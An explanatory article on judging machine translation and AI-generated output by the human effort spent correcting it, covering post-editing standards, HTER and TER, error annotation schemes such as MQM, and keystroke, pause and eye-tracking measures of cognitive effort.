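# Measuring AI Agent Output Quality by the Effort Humans Spend Correcting It

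## What correction effort is and what it assumes

Correction effort is the work a person does to make an automated system's output acceptable. Better output should need less correction, so people who build or buy these systems record edits, time or mental strain and use them to infer the output's quality. Translation researchers have tested this idea for over two decades, and others now apply it to replies, documents and code written by AI.

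A machine-translated sentence about a school inspection report, taken from *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022), shows how the inference works. The draft says that "pre-school teachers could be training to integrate languages such as French" and others in "early learn settings". The corrected version changes "training" to "trained" and "learn" to "learning", and leaves the other 28 words unchanged.

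A draft that needs only two of its thirty words corrected can still contain an error that changes its meaning. Most readers would repair "early learn settings" without noticing, but "could be training" alters the report, because readers could take it to mean that the teachers are already in training, when the inspectors had suggested that someone train them. The corrected sentence also doesn't show whether the corrector compared the other 28 words with the original or just skimmed them.

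### Light and full correction

Translators use the term post-editing for correcting a machine translation until it meets a stated standard. A post-editor works with three texts (the source, the draft and the final version), while a translator works with two. ISO's *Translation services* (2017), the international standard for post-editing, distinguishes full post-editing, which aims at "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation", from light post-editing, which aims at a "merely comprehensible text". Under the more practical guidelines from the industry group TAUS, editors at both levels reuse as much of the draft as possible and check that nothing is missing or added. In light post-editing, the editor stops once the meaning is right and skips purely stylistic changes. Full post-editing also includes correcting grammar, punctuation and formatting.

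The levels are harder to apply than to define. O'Brien thinks an editor following the light guidelines would probably leave both errors in the sentence about the teachers, though this is debatable because "training" does shift the meaning. An editor following the full guidelines must fix both, but that takes only a few seconds. The same draft therefore gets zero edits or two, depending on the instructions. Another of her drafts, "it reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum", needs rewriting at either level.

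The standard is under revision. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the German edition of the new draft, replaces "machine translation" in the title with "non-human translation" and has an annex on the subject, with sections on generative AI and large language models. Crossley reports in *ISO 18587*, a commentary for the trade body ATC, that the revisers are keeping light and full post-editing but letting the customer's specifications guide the choice between them. Outside translation, researchers have to write their own standard. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses one close to light post-editing for language model answers. An answer needs an edit if its reasoning is faulty, even if its conclusion is correct, but not if it is only wordy.

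### Edits, time and thought

The translation researcher Hans Krings, whose German study appeared in English in 2001, separated three kinds of effort, and most later work keeps his terms. Technical effort is the work of deleting, inserting and moving text, counted as edits or keystrokes. Temporal effort is the time the correction takes, including reading and checking. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding a problem and deciding what to do about it. Researchers can't observe cognitive effort directly, so they infer it from pauses, eye movements or what editors report.

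Technical effort is the easiest to measure, because anyone who has kept both versions can compute it afterwards. The usual tool is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another, which depends on what counts as a change. Levenshtein distance, the basic version, counts single characters inserted, deleted or substituted, so "drink" is one step from "drunk", and "He drinks" is six from "He is drinking". The corrected sentence about the teachers is six characters from its draft but only two words. Translation research mostly counts edits in words and divides by the length of the text, as in HTER, which the next section covers. *StepWrite* (2025), a study of a tool that drafts text from speech, similarly defines "revision effort" as the words that users inserted, deleted or replaced to reach an acceptable version.

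All such counts weigh changes by size. *MindCopilot* (2026) argues that character-level distance gives a corrected fact the same weight as a trivial letter change, and so understates the work of repairing an AI draft's content.

An error can also take more of one kind of effort than another. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, explains that time includes both typing and thinking. Some errors are obvious but require a lot of typing, while others require long thought and a few keystrokes. Krings held that in such cases the thinking should determine how much effort an error involves. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, illustrate the difficulty with the English phrase "unless you ask us not to", which the machine translated into Finnish as roughly "except if you ask us to be". Five translation students repaired it in five different ways. One kept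 the structure and supplied the missing verb. Two rebuilt the clause around the verb "forbid", which is more idiomatic Finnish. Another removed a grammatically necessary word and left the phrase broken. Koponen and Salmi decline to say which solution took the most effort, and they warn that the smallest edit is not necessarily the easiest.

### Why people measure it

Ten readers who score a translation from one to five will disagree, partly about the text and partly about what a four means. Correction effort avoids the rating scale because it is measured in minutes or changed words, which need no explanation and which somebody pays for. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, notes that agencies often price post-editing by the hour or by how closely the draft matches the final text, so a bad measure leads to the wrong pay. Effort also has a natural break-even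 point, the from-scratch baseline, which is the effort of doing the same task with no draft. A draft that takes more effort than this to correct is worse than having no draft.

There is evidence that the inference holds on average. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) gave professional English–Spanish translators the output of different systems. Each extra point of BLEU, an automatic score of similarity to a reference translation, cut editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3–4%. The translators edited the lowest-scoring system's output the most, but it still had the lowest quality after correction. Editing effort therefore captured only part of the difference between the systems. It would have captured all of it if the translators had brought every draft up to the same level.

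### Where edits and errors go

Two sums keep these things apart.

*Observed effort = checking + repairing noticed errors + unnecessary edits*

*Errors in the final version = missed errors + badly repaired errors + newly introduced errors*

Checking takes effort even when the draft is perfect. An unnecessary edit is a change to something that was already acceptable. Missed errors show up only as a lower total effort, because nobody repairs an error they don't notice. Arthern had already drawn these distinctions in 1987, in a scale for rating people who revise human translations. It had categories for needless changes and for errors they missed or introduced.

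Suppose each repair takes one edit. Draft A has four errors, and its corrector fixes them all. Draft B has ten errors, but its corrector is in a hurry and notices only four, repairing three and botching the other. Draft C has one error. Its corrector fixes it, then rewords three phrases that were fine and damages one of them.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 4 | 10 | 1 |
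| Repaired correctly | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Repaired badly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Unnecessary edits | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Edits counted** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| **Errors in the final version** | **0** | **7** | **1** |

Anyone comparing the drafts with their final versions would judge the three equally good. Measuring editing time might be even more misleading, because a hurried pass over B can easily take less time than a careful pass over A. To get the true number of errors from the edit count, we would have to subtract the unnecessary edits and add the missed errors, but comparing the two texts doesn't show how many there were of either.

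Koponen and Salmi had five students lightly post-edit the same machine translation, a page of BBC instructions for sending in material, and judged every change. Of 679 edited words, 377 were successful repairs, 235 were harmless but unnecessary, 20 were failed repairs, 36 introduced errors where there had been none, and 11 were mixed cases. The students also missed 36 needed changes. The five versions therefore contained 679 edits where about 444 were needed. One student changed 26% of the words and another changed 50%. The student who changed the fewest words accounted for more than half of the missed changes.

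The distortion can reverse a ranking. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the experiment to 33 students and compared three translation systems: one built on hand-written rules, one statistical and one neural. The last column here shows their counts after the correction just described.

| System | Edits made | Unnecessary edits | Needed edits missed | Edits the draft needed |
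|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1,972 | 1,264 | 80 | 788 |
| Neural | 1,667 | 623 | 49 | 1,093 |
| Statistical | 1,499 | 430 | 56 | 1,125 |

The rule-based system ranks worst of the three by edits made but best by edits needed, though the text was only 27 sentences long. Much of the surplus came from students deleting pronouns that the system had written out but that Finnish allows a writer to drop. Koponen and colleagues suggest that the students were reacting to stilted prose. Under a full standard, some of those deletions might count as repairs, and the ranking could shift again. The deletions also took little typing, and the rule-based output needed the fewest keystrokes per word in two of the three blocks of text.

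An edit count therefore measures the quality of a draft only if the corrector notices the errors, fixes them correctly, changes nothing else and applies a consistent standard. None of these conditions can be taken for granted. A 2013 thesis by de Almeida, cited by Koponen and Salmi, found that post-editors failed to make essential changes in 11–15% of cases and introduced errors in about 5%, while 16–25% of cases were matters of preference. One suspected reason for the missed changes is anchoring, the influence of a first proposal on later judgment, which a later section examines. Standards can also vary. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites earlier work in which experts edited a draft differently depending on whether they believed an AI had written it. Heavy editing may also leave the main differences in place. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific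 Writing* (2026), people revising AI-written abstracts averaged 300 edit actions per session, yet the abstracts still differed from human-written ones in structure and coherence, as they had before.

Some research avoids the problem by defining errors in terms of edits. Koponen's thesis uses a definition from 1982, under which an error is any feature that "causes the posteditor to put pen to paper". That is reasonable in a study of what editors do, and she states that the quality of their final text is outside her scope. But the definition is circular as a measure of the draft, because errors the editor misses don't count and unnecessary edits count as errors.

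### What an agent hands over

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns a finished result. In software development, that result is often a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others review before they are merged into a project.

A corrector can check a translated sentence against its source in a minute, but a pull request may touch dozens of files, and the mistake may be in a file that the agent should have changed but didn't. Checking can then take up most of the observed effort. Reviewers do have an aid that translators lack, because they can run the code's tests. The agent can run those tests too, and may have revised its work several times before anyone sees it. If the reviewer then asks the agent to try again instead of editing the code, the reviewer's technical effort is a line or two of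 text, however bad the code was.

For long documents, edit distance can also understate how useful a draft was. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a professional filled in a client's form starting from the draft of a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents share the work. Excluding the client's questions, which appear in both texts and would inflate the overlap, 7.9% of the system's answer text reached the submission, although about a fifth of what the professional submitted matched the draft. That is a very poor result by edit distance, but the paper interprets the draft as scaffolding, useful to a writer though poor as finished copy. None of the draft's text survived in the pricing answers, where the system had deliberately left a placeholder for a person to fill in. An edit count includes replacing that placeholder as correction, although the person was completing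 a part of the task the system had left undone, not repairing an error or making an unnecessary edit.

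## Counting edits: the 2006 test of HTER

The standard edit count in translation research is HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). Snover, Dorr and colleagues tested it alongside a simpler measure, TER, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006). Both measures count edits in the same way, but TER compares a draft with a reference translation that a human translator wrote independently from the same source, while HTER compares the draft with a corrected version of itself.

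### How TER counts

TER is the smallest number of edits that would turn the draft into the reference, divided by the reference's length:

*TER = edits ÷ average number of words in the references*

If there are several references, the edits counted are those needed to reach the closest one. An edit can insert, delete, or substitute a word, or shift a block of consecutive words to another place. Each shift counts as one edit, even if it moves ten words across the whole sentence. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

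Snover and colleagues illustrate this with a news sentence whose reference has 13 words.

| Step | Text after the step | Edits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times | 0 |
| Shift "this week" | The Saudis denied this week information published in the New York Times | 1 |
| Substitute "Saudi Arabia" for "the Saudis" | Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the New York Times | 3 |
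| Insert "American" | Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times | 4 |

Four edits over 13 words give a TER of 31%. Without the shift, the shortest route to the reference takes six edits, or 46%.

Shifts make the count realistic, but they make the minimum number of edits hard to find. If the only edits are insertions, deletions and substitutions, a standard algorithm finds the exact minimum quickly. With block moves the problem is NP-complete, and an exact search is far too slow. Snover and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the shift that most reduces the number of other edits until no shift helps, then counts the edits that remain. It considers a shift only if the moved words exactly match the reference at their destination and both places were mismatched beforehand. In the example, moving "this week" adds one edit and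 cuts the others from six to three. A greedy search can miss a better combination of moves, so its result is sometimes higher than the true minimum, though never lower.

### From a fixed reference to a corrected draft

A score of 31% is harsh for that draft, which is fluent and lacks only the word "American". The other three edits come from wording the same content differently. Someone correcting the draft would only add the missing word, for a score of one edit divided by 13 words, or about 8%.

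HTER is meant to capture that second figure. A person edits the draft until it is fluent and means the same as the references, and the program counts the edits between the two versions. The edited version stands in for the nearest acceptable translation, which the program can't find itself because no one can list all the acceptable translations. The program still divides by the length of the original references because, as Snover and colleagues note, editors could otherwise lower their scores by writing long corrections.

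The gap between HTER and TER can be large even for a bad draft. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, a workshop talk by Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, scores one garbled sentence both ways. The sentence was five edits away from its correction, "To end conflict, the military began a blockade on October 6", and nine away from the independent reference, "The military initiated a blockade October sixth to eliminate clashes". The reference has 11 words and punctuation marks, so the HTER is 45% and the TER is 82%.

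### The experiment

Snover and colleagues took 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation, each with four reference translations. They used 200 machine-translated drafts of these sentences, half from one of the best systems in that evaluation and half from one of the weaker ones. Two judges had already scored the drafts for fluency and for how much of the meaning they preserved. Four native English speakers, working only in English, corrected the drafts and relied on the references for the meaning. Two of them corrected each draft, taking three to seven minutes per sentence.

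| Edits per 100 reference words | TER, four references | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Deletions | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Substitutions | 25.8 | 14.6 |
| Shifts | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| **Total** | **49.6** | **33.5** |

The edit rate fell by about a third, mostly because there were fewer substitutions. Presumably many of the words that differed from the references were synonyms, which the editors did not change.

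HTER also correlated better with the judges' averaged scores, at 0.630, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. TER with four references reached 0.539, and BLEU, the similarity score introduced earlier, reached 0.391. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.478 with each other. Snover and colleagues concluded that human evaluators should correct the draft and count the errors instead of giving subjective scores.

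HTER had a correlation of 0.630 with the average of the two judges' scores, while the judges had a correlation of 0.478 with each other. This comparison slightly favors HTER, because the average of two judges is less noisy than either judge alone. HTER's correlations with the individual judges were 0.506 and 0.575, still higher than the judges' correlation with each other. But a correlation of 0.630 accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the averaged scores. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in those scores, given how little the judges agreed.

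The editors' average HTER also varied, from 29.9 to 36.4. Part of that range may come from the sentences themselves, since the editors didn't all correct the same drafts. But on individual sentences, the standard deviation between editors was 6.8 points. The two systems were far apart in quality, scoring 39.7 and 27.2. Two systems of similar quality could easily change rank if different people corrected their output.

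### A minimum, not a natural correction

Snover and colleagues coached the editors to keep the count low. The editors learned which changes TER counts and compared techniques for reducing their scores, and the editing tool displayed a running total. Without these measures, they explain, people would make whatever correction was easiest, such as copying in one of the references, and HTER would be much higher.

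HTER in its original form therefore measures the distance from a draft to the nearest acceptable text, not the edits someone would make if asked to fix the draft. Researchers now often use the same name for edits made in ordinary post-editing, when nobody is trying to minimise the number of changes. Editors' habits then affect the score more. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the average HTER of translators differed from that of language-technology experts by more than ten points.

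Coached editors also vary in skill. In an earlier pilot with more experienced editors, correcting the draft halved the edit rate instead of cutting it by a third. Snover and colleagues attributed the smaller reduction in the later test to newer staff and tighter time limits.

Once the corrections were finished, other editors checked them for fluency and meaning without seeing the machine's drafts. They changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, and the average HTER rose. The first editors had "typically erred in favor of the system output", mostly by overlooking small errors such as a wrong verb tense. In a 25-word sentence, 0.63 extra edits would add about 2.5 points to HTER. So the first editors under-corrected even in the experiment that established HTER, although they had training, several minutes per sentence and four reference translations.

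### A pass mark for military translation

HTER became the official measure of GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to translate Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English. Przybocki, Sanders and Le, who prepared the evaluation at the US standards institute NIST, explain why in *Edit Distance*. Background studies had shown what edit rate corresponded to translations that military personnel could use directly, so that rate could serve as a pass mark.

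Five people first corrected the same ten Arabic documents as translated by three systems. The editors' totals ranged from 584 to 649 edits for the best system and from 962 to 1,178 for the weakest. A bad draft leaves more room for clever fixes, so editors agree less about how many edits it needs. In a second trial, on Chinese news, edit counts had an average correlation of 0.831 with careful judgments of meaning, against 0.764 for BLEU. The 0.831 is well above the 0.630 of the earlier experiment, probably because this trial compared whole documents, where errors in scoring single sentences tend to cancel out.

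*Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes the second phase of the full GALE evaluation, in which 36 editors worked through 1.56 million words, a total that counts each text once for every review. A batch of 1,200 words took about three hours. Two editors corrected each draft independently, and another editor then checked each correction. In the 2006 test, the second check had raised the edit count. In GALE, the checkers also had instructions "to reduce edits where possible". For example, one draft read "The in" where the reference had "OK, very nice", and the recommended correction was "Nice".

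Cieri and colleagues report that the version of each segment with the lowest score became the official result. This makes sense if the aim is to find the true minimum number of edits, but it also favours versions in which an editor wrongly left an error uncorrected, since that saves an edit. GALE relied on the second editors and on managers' spot checks to catch such cases.

The pass marks were strict. According to Language Log's *HTER* (2008), 90% of the translated newswire had to score at least 80% for Arabic and 75% for Chinese, where the score is 100 minus HTER. That allows at most one edit for every five reference words in Arabic and one for every four in Chinese. Chinese results were disappointing even against the lower target.

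### The challenge from direct assessment

HTER also became a training target for quality estimation, which means predicting how good a draft is from only the source and the draft, without a reference translation. A translation agency could use these predictions to decide which drafts to correct and which to have a translator redo from scratch. Researchers need drafts of known quality to build and test quality estimation systems, and HTER gave them a score for each draft. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, ran competitions in predicting these scores.

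In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) thought the field was trusting HTER on too little evidence. The 2006 experiment covered one language pair. Its two systems came from opposite ends of the quality range, which tends to inflate a correlation, because almost any measure can tell very good drafts from very bad ones. The coaching also gave HTER an unfair advantage over rival formulas applied to the same corrections, since the editors had practised lowering the HTER score.

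Graham and colleagues repeated the test with drafts from 131 systems in nine language pairs. Volunteers corrected the drafts without coaching, making "as few changes as possible". For comparison, crowd workers used a method called direct assessment, scoring each draft from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the meaning of the reference. The researchers excluded workers who couldn't reliably tell a draft from a deliberately damaged copy, and averaged at least 15 scores per draft.

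HTER's correlation with these averages ranged from 0.543 for English–German to 0.779 for German–English, and it was below 0.6 in three of the nine pairs. Some pairs had only 70 drafts, so part of that range is probably due to chance. The original figure of 0.630 falls within the range, so the new results are consistent with it. A version of BLEU applied to the corrected drafts did significantly better than HTER in two pairs and about equally well in the others. HTER still did far better than ordinary TER, which uses a fixed reference and had correlations of only 0.041 to 0.508.

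Graham and colleagues got a more damaging result when they rescored 17 systems from the 2013 quality estimation competition, using direct assessment instead of HTER as the correct answer. The two measures correlated at 0.678 for these English–Spanish drafts, which is fairly high for HTER, but the rankings still changed. The system that came fifth under HTER moved to first and significantly outperformed all the others, while the second-placed system fell to seventh.

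They also found drafts with an HTER of zero but poor human scores. Crowd workers gave two such drafts 43%. One was a Spanish version of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought", which was ungrammatical, but the post-editor had left it untouched. The other translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo", a simple man. This draft was acceptable, but the workers scored it low because they compared it with the reference, which said "a sincere man", instead of the English original.

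Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) replied in *Estimating post-editing effort* that the right measure depends on what the translation is for. If someone is going to correct it, the measure should reflect how long that will take. They timed five professional translators correcting 1,047 English–Spanish segments. Averaged over the five, HTER's correlation with editing time per word was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for direct assessment and 0.30 for TER with an independent reference.

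HTER's lead is partly due to the study's design, because the edits and the times came from the same people working on the same segments. Scarton and colleagues also checked how well one translator's HTER predicted the time taken by the other four. In that test, HTER beat direct assessment for only three of the five translators. HTER is still a reasonable guide to how long a correction will take, but its advantage over a crowd's opinion is much smaller when a different person does the correcting.

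### One word, wrong meaning

Scarton and colleagues give an example of what an edit count leaves out. The source says not to buy a product because "it's their craziest invention", and the machine drops the "not":

*Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!*

Restoring the word takes one edit. The correct sentence has nine words, ignoring punctuation, so HTER is 11%. Another draft, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", needs at least five edits to become a normal sentence of 14 words, so its HTER is at least 36%. The first draft scores about three times better on HTER, even though it gives the opposite of the intended advice and any customer can understand the battery sentence.

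For a manager estimating correction effort, that ranking may be right, since a post-editor who spots the missing "not" can restore it in a second or two. But the draft is grammatical, so the editor has to check the source to see the error. If the editor misses it, HTER falls from 11% to zero.

Snover and colleagues knew that weighting all edits equally was a simplification. They described the weight of a shift as "somewhat arbitrary" and suggested that better weights might improve the measure. But giving each kind of edit its own weight would still count inserting "not" the same as inserting "very", because both are insertions.

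In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) train a quality estimation system on corrections of commercial texts such as product listings and software menus. They found TER unstable on short segments, so they switched to a character-based score. They also deduct 20 points whenever a reviewer had to correct a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated, because these serious errors may take only a small edit to fix.

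### Marking errors by severity

Translation evaluation has since moved to having people mark errors directly, mainly using the MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) framework. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021) set out the version that became standard at WMT. A professional translator reads the draft beside its source, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The draft's score is the sum of the penalties for its errors.

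| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error, such as a changed meaning | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A dropped "not" would normally be a major error and count as much as five minor ones. Matters of taste add nothing to the score, though they inflate edit counts. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from one to ten for major errors and chose five partly for a practical reason: it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems.

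The weights considerably change how much each type of error counts. In the English–German data, punctuation made up 20% of all marked errors but under 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. Mistranslations made up a third of the errors and over half of the points. Only 12% of all errors were major.

Freitag and colleagues were mainly reacting to problems with direct assessment, the method that Graham and colleagues had recommended over HTER. In WMT's 2020 evaluation, people had rated drafts on a scale of 0 to 100, and their rankings looked implausible. One of three human translations into German came last of ten entries, behind every machine. In Chinese–English, the only human translation with a score also came last. When professionals marked errors, human translations took the top places in both language pairs. The crowd raters seem to have preferred literal translations, which are easier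 to check. WMT had also collected fewer than one usable rating per segment on average, whereas Graham and colleagues had averaged at least 15, so the failure doesn't refute direct assessment done with that many ratings. It does show that the method can fail when organisers can't afford so many and the drafts are so good that they differ little in quality.

Marking a segment with MQM can be up to ten times as expensive as scoring it, and it requires trained experts. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method in which annotators mark each error as major or minor without categorizing it, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In a test on 12 machine systems and one human translation, the method ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an independent MQM evaluation, the same percentage as a repeat of MQM with new annotators.

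For a time, WMT's quality estimation task covered both direct assessment and post-editing effort, and its *Results on the Quality Estimation Shared Task* ranks predictions of each separately. The 2026 competition uses a version of Error Span Annotation as the correct answer throughout (WMT, 2026). Participants predict the location and severity of errors, the overall score, and whether a segment is free of errors and can be published without anyone checking it. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the underlying human evaluation, and annotators rated 49% of them major. Post-editing now has a different role at WMT, which encourages translators to produce the reference translations by correcting machine output.

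People still disagree when they mark errors. On the same English–German segments, the original MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new group that Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the passages marked by different human annotators overlapped by at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical. Annotators can therefore rank systems consistently over hundreds of segments and still disagree about which words in a sentence are wrong.

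## Measuring mental effort: think-aloud, pauses and eye movements

Krings considered mental effort the decisive part of correction effort and tried to measure it by having post-editors think aloud. Later researchers timed the pauses in editors' typing, tracked their eye movements and asked them how hard they had worked.

### Krings and thinking aloud

Krings ran his experiments in 1989 and 1990, when few people were used to editing on a screen, so his post-editors wrote their corrections in pencil on printouts. *Krings, Hans P. (2001): Repairing Texts* (Kittredge, 2002), a review of the English edition of Krings's 1994 German thesis, describes the materials as instructional texts that the SYSTRAN and METAL systems had translated between German, English and French. In many of the experiments, the editors commented aloud as they worked, then listened to the recording and added remarks. Some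 experiments restricted the editors' access to the source text. Krings also compared post-editing with translation from scratch.

Krings cut this talk into short units, using rules that Vieira (2017) later reused in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*. A new unit starts when the speaker pauses for at least a second, switches between reading the text and commenting on it, tries another solution or begins to write. Krings then worked out which mental processes the talk revealed. Vieira (2015), in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, gives the breakdown for editing with the source, measured by the number of processes rather than the time spent on them: 43.5% involved composing the new text, 15.2% writing it down, 9.7% dealing with the machine's draft and 8.6% dealing with the source.

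Krings estimated effort by counting how often an editor's attention moved between the source text, the draft, the new version and reference works. More frequent moves suggested that the editor was making more comparisons and working in a more fragmented way.

Koponen reports that editors who couldn't see the source still corrected 79% of the errors. They fixed more than 90% of errors in word order, punctuation and style, but only 54% of those where the machine had chosen the wrong part of speech, such as a noun for a verb. The errors they left seriously changed the meaning. They were also slightly faster than editors who had the source, so editing time would have made the drafts look better when editors were less able to check them. Krings didn't consider editing without the source viable.

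Krings found that drafts of middling quality took more effort to edit than poor ones, which makes it hard to infer quality from effort. He thought this was because editors keep a middling sentence without fully trusting it, so they repeatedly compare it with the source. The translation scholar Birgitta Englund Dimitrova adds that a targeted repair takes more thought than discarding a sentence and rewriting it. If they are right, low mental effort can mean either that a draft was very good or that the editor gave up on repairing it.

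Krings's way of measuring effort could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who abandons a draft has one fewer text to compare, so the count of attention shifts may fall even if translating the sentence from scratch is hard.

### What talking changes

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended thinking aloud in 1980, arguing that saying a thought doesn't change the thinking if the thought is already in words. Translation seems to meet that condition. But Vieira cites evidence from Krings and from a 2003 study by Arnt Lykke Jakobsen that talking slows translators down and makes them break the text into smaller pieces. Jakobsen also found that translations made while talking tended to be better. The talkers were apparently working more carefully than they otherwise would have, which is a problem if the aim is to measure how much care a draft normally gets.

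The transcripts are incomplete too. Practised steps happen automatically, without reaching the part of memory that people can report from, and someone with several thoughts at once can voice only one of them. Some people find it hard to talk while they work, and Vieira had to exclude one of ten participants for this reason.

Vieira avoided the problem by using two groups. Nine people thought aloud while correcting English machine translations of two French news articles. Another 19 corrected the same texts in silence, rating their effort after every sentence, while a camera tracked their eyes. The think-aloud data correlated with the silent group's eye movements and ratings, which talking couldn't have affected. On sentences that the silent group found demanding, the think-aloud group talked more about grammar and word choice, but not significantly more about discourse or how readers would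 use the text. So thinking aloud seems to be a usable way to tell which sentences are hard, even though it changes how long they take to correct.

### Keystrokes and pauses

A keystroke log records the time of every key press and mouse click, so it captures work that leaves no trace in the final text. *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) gives the example of an editor who starts to change a sentence, then changes their mind and restores the draft. HTER for that sentence is zero, even though the editor spent effort typing and thinking.

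Editors spend most of their time reading, and the number of keystrokes depends heavily on personal habit. Researchers have therefore paid more attention to the gaps between keystrokes, assuming that people stop typing when they need to think. In 2006, O'Brien measured the pause ratio, the share of editing time spent in pauses. She expected it to rise for sentences with features that machines translate badly, but it didn't. Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone (2012), in *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, proposed a measure that also depends on the number of pauses, reasoning that difficult edits produce clusters of short pauses, which barely affect total pause time. Later researchers added a simpler measure, the number of pauses per word.

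*Pause ratio = total pause time ÷ total editing time*

*Average pause ratio = average length of a pause ÷ average editing time per word*

*Pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words*

High effort should produce a high pause-to-word ratio but a low average pause ratio, because the pauses are many and short. The 2012 case study did find higher average pause ratios for the less demanding segments.

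Here is an invented log for a ten-word draft, "He drink the coffee, read the paper and leave early".

| Seconds | What the editor does | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Reads | 4.0 |
| 4–5 | Changes "drink" to "drinks" | |
| 5–5.5 | Stops | 0.5 |
| 5.5–6.5 | Changes "read" to "reads" | |
| 6.5–7 | Stops | 0.5 |
| 7–8 | Changes "leave" to "leaves" | |
| 8–10 | Rereads and confirms | 2.0 |

The editor spends ten seconds on ten words, or one second per word. That time includes four pauses, which total seven seconds and average 1.75 seconds. The average pause ratio is 1.75 ÷ 1 = 1.75, the pause-to-word ratio is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and the pause ratio is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The average pause ratio always equals the pause ratio divided by the pause-to-word ratio, so the three are not independent pieces of evidence.

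The results also depend on how long a gap must be to count as a pause. If the minimum were one second, the two half-second stops would no longer count, and the pause-to-word ratio would halve. Lacruz and colleagues recommend 0.3 seconds. Ordinary typing can leave gaps of 0.15 seconds or more between letters, so a threshold of 0.2 seconds could mistake slow typing for thinking. In their data, the threshold affected the size of the ratio more than the ranking of segments. The average ratio fell from 0.58 at 0.3 seconds to 0.43 at 0.5 seconds, but the two sets of ratios had a correlation of 0.96.

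Koponen lists several reasons an editor might pause: planning, reading new text, assessing existing text and looking something up. Stopping to answer a message leaves the same gap in the log, so we can't tell from a pause alone what the editor was doing.

### One edit and half a minute's thought

The coffee sentence needs three edits but hardly any thought. All three verbs have the same fault, and an editor who notices it in the first can fix the others without consulting the source.

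Suppose a draft reads "On Fridays Helen Monica helps with the accounts and bills" (the muddled names come from an example by Lacruz and colleagues). Moving one word gives "Helen helps Monica", and moving a different one gives "Monica helps Helen". Both repairs take one edit and produce good English, but only one matches the source, so the editor must check who is helping whom. That might take 27 seconds, followed by one second to move the word and two to reread.

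| | Coffee | Helen and Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 3 | 1 |
| HTER, ignoring punctuation | 30% | 10% |
| Total time | 10 s | 30 s |
| Pause ratio | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Average pause ratio | 1.75 | 4.83 |
| Pause-to-word ratio | 0.4 | 0.2 |

HTER scores the coffee sentence as three times worse than the other. The two newer pause measures also rate it as more demanding, because the editor paused four times while correcting it and only twice while correcting the other. Only total time and the old pause ratio put the sentences in the right order. The newer measures work when difficulty interrupts the typing, but they can't distinguish a hard problem from slow reading if the editor finishes thinking before touching the keyboard.

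### Eye movements and effort ratings

When people read, their eyes jump from one spot to the next, stopping at each to take in a few words. Each stop is called a fixation. Eye-tracking researchers usually treat more or longer fixations as a sign of more mental work. They assume that people think about the word they are looking at and start as soon as they see it.

Vieira reviews the evidence against this assumption. People can attend to things they aren't looking directly at, and they continue to process a word while their eyes are moving to the next. He still thinks the link is close enough to be useful. Another problem is that the number of fixations rises the longer someone looks at a sentence, for whatever reason. Average fixation length avoids that problem, but it tends to differ only slightly between good and bad drafts.

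Unlike a keystroke log, eye tracking can show whether an editor was reading the source or the draft during a pause. But it constrains the work. To get clean data, Vieira showed the silent group one sentence at a time and didn't let them look anything up.

Ratings are the cheapest method. Vieira's participants rated their effort from one ("very, very low mental effort") to nine. Of these measures, only ratings directly concern how hard the work felt, but boredom, tiredness and the edits themselves can affect them. Someone who has just retyped half a sentence may rate it as difficult because they remember the typing.

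### How far the measures agree

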